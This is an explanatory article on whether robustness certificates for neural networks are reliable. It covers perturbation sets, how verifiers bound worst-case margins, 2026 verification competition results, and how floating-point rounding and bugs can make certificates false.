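# Whether fixed adversarial perturbation sets give reliable robustness certificates for neural networks

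## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a stated set of variations on one original input. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most one shade of grey in each pixel. Researchers began to pursue such proofs seriously in the late 2010s, after new attacks broke a series of defences that had withstood earlier, weaker ones. The proof covers only the stated set, which someone has to choose in advance, usually without knowing which changes will occur in use. A certificate's reliability therefore depends on the choice of set as well as on the proof.

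A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Write s(k, x) for the score of class k on input x, and y for the correct class. The margin is

m(x) = s(y, x) − max s(k, x), where k runs over every class other than y.

The answer is correct while m(x) is positive and wrong once it is negative.

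A four-pixel image illustrates the arithmetic. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the image shows a vertical stroke, with brightness 0.8 in the two left pixels and 0.2 in the two right pixels. A toy classifier with two classes scores "vertical" as the sum of the top-left and bottom-left pixels, and "horizontal" as the sum of the top-left and top-right pixels, which a stroke along the top would light up. The scores are 1.6 and 1.0, so the margin is 0.6. The top-left pixel cancels, so the margin is the bottom-left brightness minus the top-right brightness.

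In large networks the margin can collapse under changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, typically very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong although a person would classify it as before. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Biggio's and Szegedy's groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks, using the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each input value). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial examples take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Tests on known cases give no guarantee about changes that nobody tried.

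A certificate deals with all the permitted changes at once. Let S(x) be the perturbation set of x, meaning the set of changed inputs over which the network has to keep its answer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe it as all the points that an adversary may choose. The certificate is a proof of one inequality:

min m(x′) > 0, where x′ runs over S(x).

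If the smallest margin in the set is positive, the correct class has the top score at every member, so no member can change the answer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, define a network as robust at x if and only if this minimum is positive. A claim of robustness in this sense is either true or false. ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of a picture that a network labels "car". The label either would or would not change if someone altered the value of an arbitrary pixel.

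Suppose that S(x) lets each of the four pixels move by up to 0.2 in either direction. The margin is smallest when the bottom-left pixel drops to 0.6 and the top-right one rises to 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.2. The toy classifier therefore gives the same answer for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set. If the allowance grows to 0.3, the smallest margin is zero. Some authors report a distance instead of a yes or no, and Brau and colleagues reserve the word "certificate" for a distance within which the answer provably cannot change.

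The inequality uses the true class y, which is known for a labelled test set but not in use, when only the network's predicted class is available. With the predicted class in place of y, the proof shows that the prediction is stable, whether it is right or wrong. For example, a classifier that returned "vertical" for every picture would get a certificate for every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate, because the proof only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class.

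### The worst case from above and from below

The minimum takes one line of arithmetic for the toy classifier, but finding it exactly for a real network can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. In practice, two kinds of program are used to bound it, one from above and the other from below.

An attack searches S(x) for a member with a low margin. The margin of any member it tries is an upper bound on the minimum margin over S(x). For example, if an attack on the four-pixel image darkens the bottom-left pixel by 0.1 and brightens the top-right one by 0.1, it finds a margin of 0.4, so the worst-case margin is at most 0.4. A member with a negative margin is a counterexample, which proves that the network fails inside the set. If an attack finds no counterexample, the set may still contain one that the attack missed, as Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

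A verifier tries to prove or refute that the margin stays positive throughout the set, typically by computing a number L that is provably no greater than the margin anywhere in the set. It usually does this by carrying ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If L is positive, the minimum margin is also positive, and the certificate follows. If L is negative, the bound may just be loose. For example, a crude verifier might bound the two toy scores separately. The "vertical" score cannot fall below 1.2 and the "horizontal" score cannot rise above 1.4, so L = 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. The margin is in fact positive throughout the set, but the verifier fails to prove it because its calculation allows the top-left pixel to be dark in one score and bright in the other, which is impossible in a single image.

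Together the two programs give

L ≤ min m(x′) ≤ U, which here reads −0.2 ≤ 0.2 ≤ 0.4.

A better attack lowers the right-hand number and a better verifier raises the left-hand one. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attack and verification in just this way, as over-estimation and under-estimation of the same quantity. (Some papers reverse the sign of the margin, and there the verifier's bound comes from above.)

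A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it can settle every case given enough time. The crude verifier above is sound and incomplete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a program that runs an attack and returns "true" whenever the attack fails is complete, since an attack cannot find a counterexample where none exists, but it is also unsound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), an early paper on complete verification, acknowledged that under a time limit a complete verifier resolves only a fraction of its cases, just as an incomplete one does.

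Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies for the stated set. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 250 of those, and a sound verifier certifies 600. Certified accuracy is then 60 per cent and accuracy under attack is 70 per cent. The share of images on which the network is robust lies between the two, an interval that Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. The attack did not break the remaining 100 images, but the verifier did not certify them either. Stronger attacks lower the upper end of the interval, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

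Accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states for its own measurements. If it is lower for the same network, images and perturbation set, the attack or the verifier has a bug. A low certified accuracy is ambiguous because either a fragile network or a loose verifier can produce it.

### Kinds of perturbation set

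All these quantities depend on S(x), so the same network on the same image has a different worst case over each kind of set.

| Kind of set | Members, for the four-pixel image | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerated set | Three pictures: every pixel 0.2 brighter; every pixel 0.2 darker; only the bottom-left pixel 0.2 darker | 0.4 |
| Box | Each pixel moves independently by up to 0.2 | 0.2 |
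| ℓ2 ball | The squares of the four changes add up to at most 0.04 | about 0.32 |
| Set traced out by an angle | The picture turned clockwise by anything from 0 to 18 degrees | 0.36 |

An enumerated set is a finite list, and checking it means running the network on each entry. A box gives every input coordinate its own interval. When the intervals are equally wide, the box is an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The ℓ2 ball uses ordinary straight-line distance, so the more one pixel changes, the less the others can change. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a circle.

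The last row is a structured perturbation, in which a few parameters move many coordinates together. It uses a crude model of rotation in which a share of each pixel's brightness moves to the next pixel clockwise. The share grows linearly from zero to one over a quarter turn, so it is one fifth at 18 degrees. The rotated images form a line in the four-dimensional space of images, whereas the box fills a solid region of it.

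The box has the lowest minimum in this example because it contains the list, the ball and the turned pictures. Enlarging a set can never raise the minimum, so a certificate over the box also covers the other three. The number of pictures in a box becomes enormous as images get larger. *FAME* (2026) considers a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images 28 pixels square, where the score for "7" has to stay highest on every altered picture in the set. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, the set would contain about 10²³⁶ pictures, far too many to list.

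Other applications need sets of other shapes. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) covers patch attacks, which alter a small region of the image, as a sticker on a road sign would. For text, an attacker might insert or delete tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the direction of the change then matters. A defender receives the altered text and needs the set around it to contain the original, so a defence against inserted tokens has to cover deletions. Boxes and balls with a constant radius avoid this complication because distance is the same in both directions.

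All these sets are fixed: researchers choose the rule for S(x) before they examine the network and apply the same rule to every network. The set depends on x but not on the network's weights, although which member is worst does depend on the weights. For the toy classifier, the worst picture in the box has a darker bottom-left pixel and a brighter top-right one. A classifier with other weights could have its worst picture in a different corner, and an exact minimisation over the box would find it there. Fixing a box is therefore different from fixing a suite of test images. The two are equivalent only when the set is enumerated.

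Fixed sets are attractive because everybody can measure against them. Zhao calls the ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity" and values it for making the adversary's power explicit and reproducible. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends such sets as a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security is critical.

### Four ways a certificate can disappoint

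The search inside the set may be incomplete. In the toy example, the attack stopped at a picture with a margin of 0.4 and missed the one at 0.2. If that picture's margin had been negative, anyone who took the failed attack as evidence of robustness would have been wrong. A sound verifier errs in the safer direction, by withholding certificates from some inputs on which the network is robust. Maleki and colleagues call these cases false negatives, and they make the network look more fragile than it is.

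Faulty arithmetic or code is more dangerous, since a verifier may then report a proof even though the set contains a counterexample. Szász and colleagues point out that current verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. The program that runs the network rounds its results, and the order of its additions can change the outcome. Verifiers can also contain bugs. To catch them, Troxell and colleagues construct networks whose robustness they can establish analytically, without a verifier.

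Even a flawless proof does not cover harmful inputs outside the perturbation set. If the stroke in the four-pixel image moves one pixel to the right, the right-hand column has brightness 0.8 and the left-hand column 0.2. A person still sees a vertical stroke, but the toy classifier's margin is now 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it answers "horizontal". The certificate over the box remains true because the shifted image was never in the box. Cullen and colleagues warn that sets built from ℓp distances, which include boxes and ℓ2 balls, are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The set's size also matters. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) acknowledges that formal methods offer no meaningful information once a perturbation exceeds the certified bounds.

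A set can also include inputs whose correct answer differs from the original's. If each pixel can change by 0.6 instead of 0.2, the box includes a picture with a top row of 0.8 and a bottom row of 0.2, which is a horizontal stroke. A certificate over that box would prove that the network calls a horizontal stroke vertical. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) attributes the problem to a mismatch between simple definitions of robustness and the way people perceive similarity in a given task. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the robustness standard distinguishes stability, which means not responding when a change in the input is noise, from sensitivity, which means responding when the change is informative.

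An analysis can miss a harmful input because its search is incomplete, its arithmetic is faulty, or the perturbation set omits that input. The set can also wrongly include an input whose correct answer differs from the original one. Even if the analysis then finds the exact minimum over the set, the requirement that the network keep its original answer for that input is mistaken. More computing time can help with an incomplete search but not with a badly chosen set.

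## How is the worst case over a box bounded?

A box around an image contains infinitely many images, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Instead, it runs the network on the whole box, with a range or a formula in place of each number. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces this style of proof to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a program correct by proving a small fact about each instruction and combining those facts. In a neural network, the instructions are the operations in its layers.

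The networks that verifiers most often handle alternate between two kinds of operation. An affine operation computes weighted sums of its inputs, using fixed weights, and adds a constant to each. An activation function is then applied to each sum separately. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden neuron is one such sum together with its ReLU.

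A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main methods. Let x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

m = 3.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer, starting from the sides of the box. If the input intervals to an affine operation with weights W and constants b have centres c and half-widths r, the output intervals have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

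In the example, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2. The margin is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the margin stays positive.

The margin never actually gets that low, because z1 equals 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, while z2 equals 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1. The inputs vary independently within the box, but the two hidden neurons both depend on x2, and intervals keep only the range of each neuron, not this dependence. The loss can recur at every later layer, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes the box of possible values as growing with each layer.

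As with the crude verifier for the four-pixel image, this loss can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false proof. The ranges contain every value the network can produce on the box, and the impossible values among them can only lower the bound. The same holds for linear bounds and zonotopes, as long as the arithmetic is exact and the code is correct.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps part of the dependence by bounding each neuron with a formula instead of a pair of numbers. The best-known methods of this kind belong to the CROWN family. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, α-CROWN, in three steps.

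The verifier first finds an interval for the input of every ReLU. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if it lies entirely below zero, the ReLU returns zero. The verifier needs an approximation only for unstable neurons, whose intervals contain both positive and negative numbers.

The second step encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

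αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The original CROWN sets α by a rule of thumb, while α-CROWN adjusts it to make the final bound as high as possible.

In the third step, the verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with whichever line is safe, until only the inputs remain. The example subtracts both ReLUs, so it needs their upper lines. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

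ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ (z1 + z2 + 4)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The margin is at least 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, which proves robustness. The input x2 cancels because it appears in z1 with a plus sign and in z2 with a minus sign. The interval method could not use this cancellation because it had already replaced z1 and z2 with numbers.

The bound is still not exact. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, z1, z2 and both ReLUs equal 1, but the upper lines allow 1.5 for each ReLU. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that, over a box, such bounds are essentially the best available to any method that treats neurons one at a time. A method that considers both neurons together can do better. For instance, it might derive that the two ReLUs never add up to more than 2, which gives the exact minimum. Finding and using such joint constraints takes more computation.

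### Zonotopes and Lipschitz bounds

A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding any multiple between −1 and 1 of each of several fixed vectors, called generators. In the plane, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each coordinate axis.

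Affine operations turn zonotopes into zonotopes, with no loss. A ReLU does not, so the verifier approximates it by a straight line and adds an interval that covers the error, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. For an input between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. The verifier can therefore write

ReLU(z1) = z1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e1 and ReLU(z2) = z2/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e2,

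where e1 and e2 are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Substituting these into the margin gives m = 2.5 − x1 − 0.5e1 − 0.5e2, so m lies between 0.5 and 4.5. The lower limit is the same as with linear bounds. The method keeps the shared x1 and x2 but treats the two errors as independent, although the inputs determine both. Each unstable neuron adds a new unknown, so the description grows as it passes through a large network.

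Lipschitz bounds take less computation. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the margin has constant K, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Kd. Brau and colleagues point out that, once a network's constant is known, certifying an input takes only one run of the network. In the example, the margin is 3.5 at the centre of the box, and every point in the box is within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the centre. The true constant is 2, so the margin is at least 1.5 throughout the box. The usual shortcut of multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives 2 × 2 = 4 and a bound of −0.5, which is no better than the interval bound. Some researchers therefore design and train networks to have small, known constants.

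For sets other than boxes, even the crude Lipschitz calculation can certify more inputs than CROWN-type methods. Chiu, Chen and colleagues tested an image classifier with 2.47 million parameters over ℓ2 balls. α-CROWN certified 2.5 per cent of the images, while multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5 per cent. CROWN-type methods construct their lines over a box, and the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The team's own method, which builds the lines directly from the ball, certified 63.5 per cent.

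### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. One way to split is by the sign of an unstable neuron's input, since the ReLU is linear on either side of zero.

Suppose the verifier splits the example on z1. Where z1 is negative or zero, the first ReLU returns zero. The second is at most 2, so the margin is at least 1.5. Where z1 is positive or zero, the first ReLU equals z1. The upper line for the second then gives a bound of only 0.5, no better than before the split. Splitting this half again, on z2, leaves two cases:

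- If z2 is also at least zero, then m = 3.5 − 2x1, which is at least 1.5.
- If z2 is at most zero, then m = 3.5 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 1.5.

The margin is at least 1.5 on every piece and equals 1.5 wherever x1 is 1, so 1.5 is the exact minimum. The linear bound of 0.5 had already proved that the margin is positive. If the constant were 2.5 instead of 3.5, however, both values would be lower by one. The linear bound would be −0.5 and the true minimum 0.5, so the verifier would need the splits to prove that the margin is positive.

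A verifier can also split the box itself. Splitting the example's box at x2 = 0 is enough to prove robustness with plain intervals, because in each half one ReLU is at most 2 and the other at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The choice of split matters, since splitting at x1 = 0 instead leaves a half in which the bound is still −0.5. Splitting the box works well for networks with a handful of inputs, such as aircraft controllers, but even a small colour photograph has thousands, so verifiers for images usually split on neurons instead.

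Splitting on neurons can also be slow, because k unstable neurons have up to 2^k combinations of signs, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Good bounds can let the verifier discard most combinations in groups, as in the example when z1 was negative, but not always. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Brau and colleagues and the lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* both credit them with the result.

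Deciding whether the box contains a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but a fast way to decide whether one exists would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Every known algorithm has a running time that grows exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable.

Some networks used to test verifiers are built from other hard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that determines whether there is a counterexample also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

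NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and does not determine how long a particular image will take to verify. Many images take seconds while others take days, and it is difficult to tell in advance which will be slow.

### The state of the art in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common problems and on rented machines of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each set of problems gets 100. In July 2026 the main track had 24 sets, for a maximum score of 2,400, and 3,373 individual problems. These were the top six of 13 entries:

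| Verifier | Score | Problems settled | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | Linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, and branch and bound on GPUs |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | Zonotopes with branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | Clause learning, borrowed from logic solvers, with bounds on the network |
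| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | Star sets, a relative of zonotopes, made more exact as needed |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | Zonotopes, splitting both inputs and neurons |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh.

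One entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It is a deliberately minimal verifier that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Some of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the problems, but this is not a certified accuracy. Many of the problems have nothing to do with images: some concern aircraft collision avoidance, for example, or power grids. A problem also counts as settled when the answer is a counterexample. And for some sets, the designers removed the images that CROWN could verify easily.

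### Certified accuracy

Six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the competition give a better measure of what certificates currently achieve. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger ones in 200 classes. The radius is the most that any colour value can change, so 2/255 means two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

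| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

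At radius 8/255, the standard CNN-7 classifies 57.19 per cent of the images correctly and has certificates for 35.49 per cent. Timeouts account for only 1.34 points of the gap. The other 20 points or so are images for which the network fails somewhere in the box, so a better verifier could not certify them.

At radius 2/255, it is less clear which network is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of its images. If all of those turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent, whereas the standard one could reach at most 72.62 per cent, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two. Across all six networks there were 2,994 timeouts, which at 1,000 seconds each add up to about 35 days of computing.

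All six networks went through certified training, which makes a network both more robust and easier to verify. This training lowers an upper bound on the network's worst-case error, usually computed by interval bound propagation. Although this is the loosest method, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results, possibly because they make the training objective change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise. Training on intervals also pushes the network towards weights for which intervals are fairly accurate.

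Pure interval training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so the best current methods, including the one Kaulen used, combine it with training on attacked images. The combined loss is not a valid bound on the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier computes them on the trained network.

The networks trained for the larger radius had fewer timeouts, although a larger box normally makes more neurons unstable. This is probably because training for a large radius has to put more weight on the interval bound, which makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the standard CNN-7 trained for radius 8/255 is 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained for 2/255.

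### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable weights and constants). GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many, and some later openly released models have about a trillion.

Even this comparison overstates what verifiers can do, because difficulty depends on the box as well as the network. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change, though others let all 150,528 input values change. An image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs. Language models are also transformers, which weight each part of the input according to the others. This involves multiplications and other operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. Ladner and colleagues list two image transformers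 in which all 3,072 inputs can change. Each has at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be bounded. Standard CROWN programs must hold a layer's weights and the coefficients of its lines on a single GPU, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread these over several GPUs. The added memory allows larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

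One way round the problem is to verify only a small part of a language system. In one of the competition's sets, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier works on a box of such lists that contains the original sentence and some rewordings. Its proof covers the small classifier but does not cover how the language model would convert a rewording that lies outside the box.

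Other researchers are trying to verify language models directly, mostly with zonotopes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses CORA to enclose a language model's values layer by layer. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, propose a way to represent sets of values for large GPT-type models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, chooses the same next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The method builds a zonotope from the model's rates of change and enlarges it by a safety factor to allow for error. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 54 per cent of 50 samples with a safety factor of 1.5, and 40 per cent with a factor of 2.

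The larger factor produced no false certificates in 150 tests on GPT-2. However, it may still be too small for other inputs, so these results are weaker than the proofs available for small image classifiers. The changes are also made to the model's internal numbers rather than to the text, and a box of radius 0.002 around those numbers might not contain even one alternative wording.

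## Can a certificate be false inside its own set?

Rounding or a bug in the verifier can make a certificate false, so the deployed network may fail on an input inside the perturbation set. Neither error comes from the choice of set.

### When the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that only every second one. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 2²⁴. Therefore

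(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both expressions equal 1. They also both equal 1 in the 64-bit format, where the same problem first appears at 2⁵³.

A single neuron may add up thousands of terms. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and on parallel hardware it can vary from one run to the next. The order affects rounding, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines, which can change the answer if the margin is close to zero.

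Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding affects both the network's calculation and the verifier's. Researchers had exploited such errors for several years. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of unmodified linear classifiers and small neural networks. They searched at the edge of the certified region, where even a tiny error can change the result. Some of the radii were wrong only in the 13th decimal place. Subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius does not solve the problem, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which even an allowance of 0.1 was too small.

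### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the ideal network, which does not round, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers are designed to be theoretically sound by rounding outward, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

The sum above, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, shows why outward rounding does not guarantee practical soundness. If a 32-bit verifier adds 2²⁴ and 1 first, it gets an interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If the verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, nothing needs rounding and it gets exactly 1. This is the correct real-number answer, but it excludes the 0 that a program outputs if it adds 2²⁴ and 1 first.

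Szász and colleagues proved that interval methods can fail in this way whenever the deployed program might add terms in any order. Sorting the terms by size does not reliably give the lowest possible output. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding it is NP-hard. A verifier can avoid this failure by using the same order and precision as the deployed program, provided the program never changes them.

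To test real verifiers, the team added hidden "detector" neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. Each detector computes a sum whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and one possible result makes the network change its answers. The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again, which gives 512. If the huge number is added before the ones, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0.

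Arithmetic precision and batch size can drastically change a deployed network's accuracy. One network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11 per cent on a GPU when the program processed one image at a time, and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten at a time.

The team then ran eight verifiers on 100 images. One verifier was β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of the images, because each of these networks changes its answers under some possible execution.

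| What the detector responds to | Environments in which the answers changed | Verifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The four verifiers that handled the harder version probably succeeded by luck, for instance because their intervals were wider. The hardest version fooled all eight, but its answers did not change in any environment the team tried. The verifiers were also given no information about how the network would run, and their proofs may well be correct for the ideal network.

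Murray built networks that would pass a simple accuracy test on the deployed system, unlike a network that gets almost everything wrong. In a digit classifier, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. This makes almost no difference with real numbers, but it increases the rounding errors about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images over ℓ2 balls of radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the 32-bit network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of the total.

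### Testing verifiers against known answers

Bugs can produce false proofs too. These proofs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult verification problems, so a reported proof looks correct if no attack finds a counterexample. Several groups have therefore built problems with known answers.

SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the developers of α,β-CROWN, includes perturbation sets with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these sets must be wrong. Ladner and colleagues included 60 SoundnessBench problems in VNN-COMP 2026, the competition described in the previous section. α,β-CROWN settled 59 correctly and got the other wrong, which was its only error in the main track. Vibecheck settled 53 without an error, while NeuralSAT settled 27 and made eight errors.

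The SAT ReLU networks encode logic puzzles. Their designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the correct verdict is known for all 100. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer verifier called Bright got all 100 right. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal verifier, made 14 errors.

Troxell and colleagues designed VeriStress-GT mainly to produce networks that are robust by construction but hard to verify. In one design, the first layers remove every trace of the perturbation. If an input x ranges from 0.6 to 1, for example, then

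ReLU(0.6 − x) + ReLU(x − 1) = 0

throughout that range. Applying this to every input gives the later layers the same numbers for every member of the box. The network is then robust however large and complicated those layers are. In another design, an optimisation program first computes the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, and the box stops just short of it.

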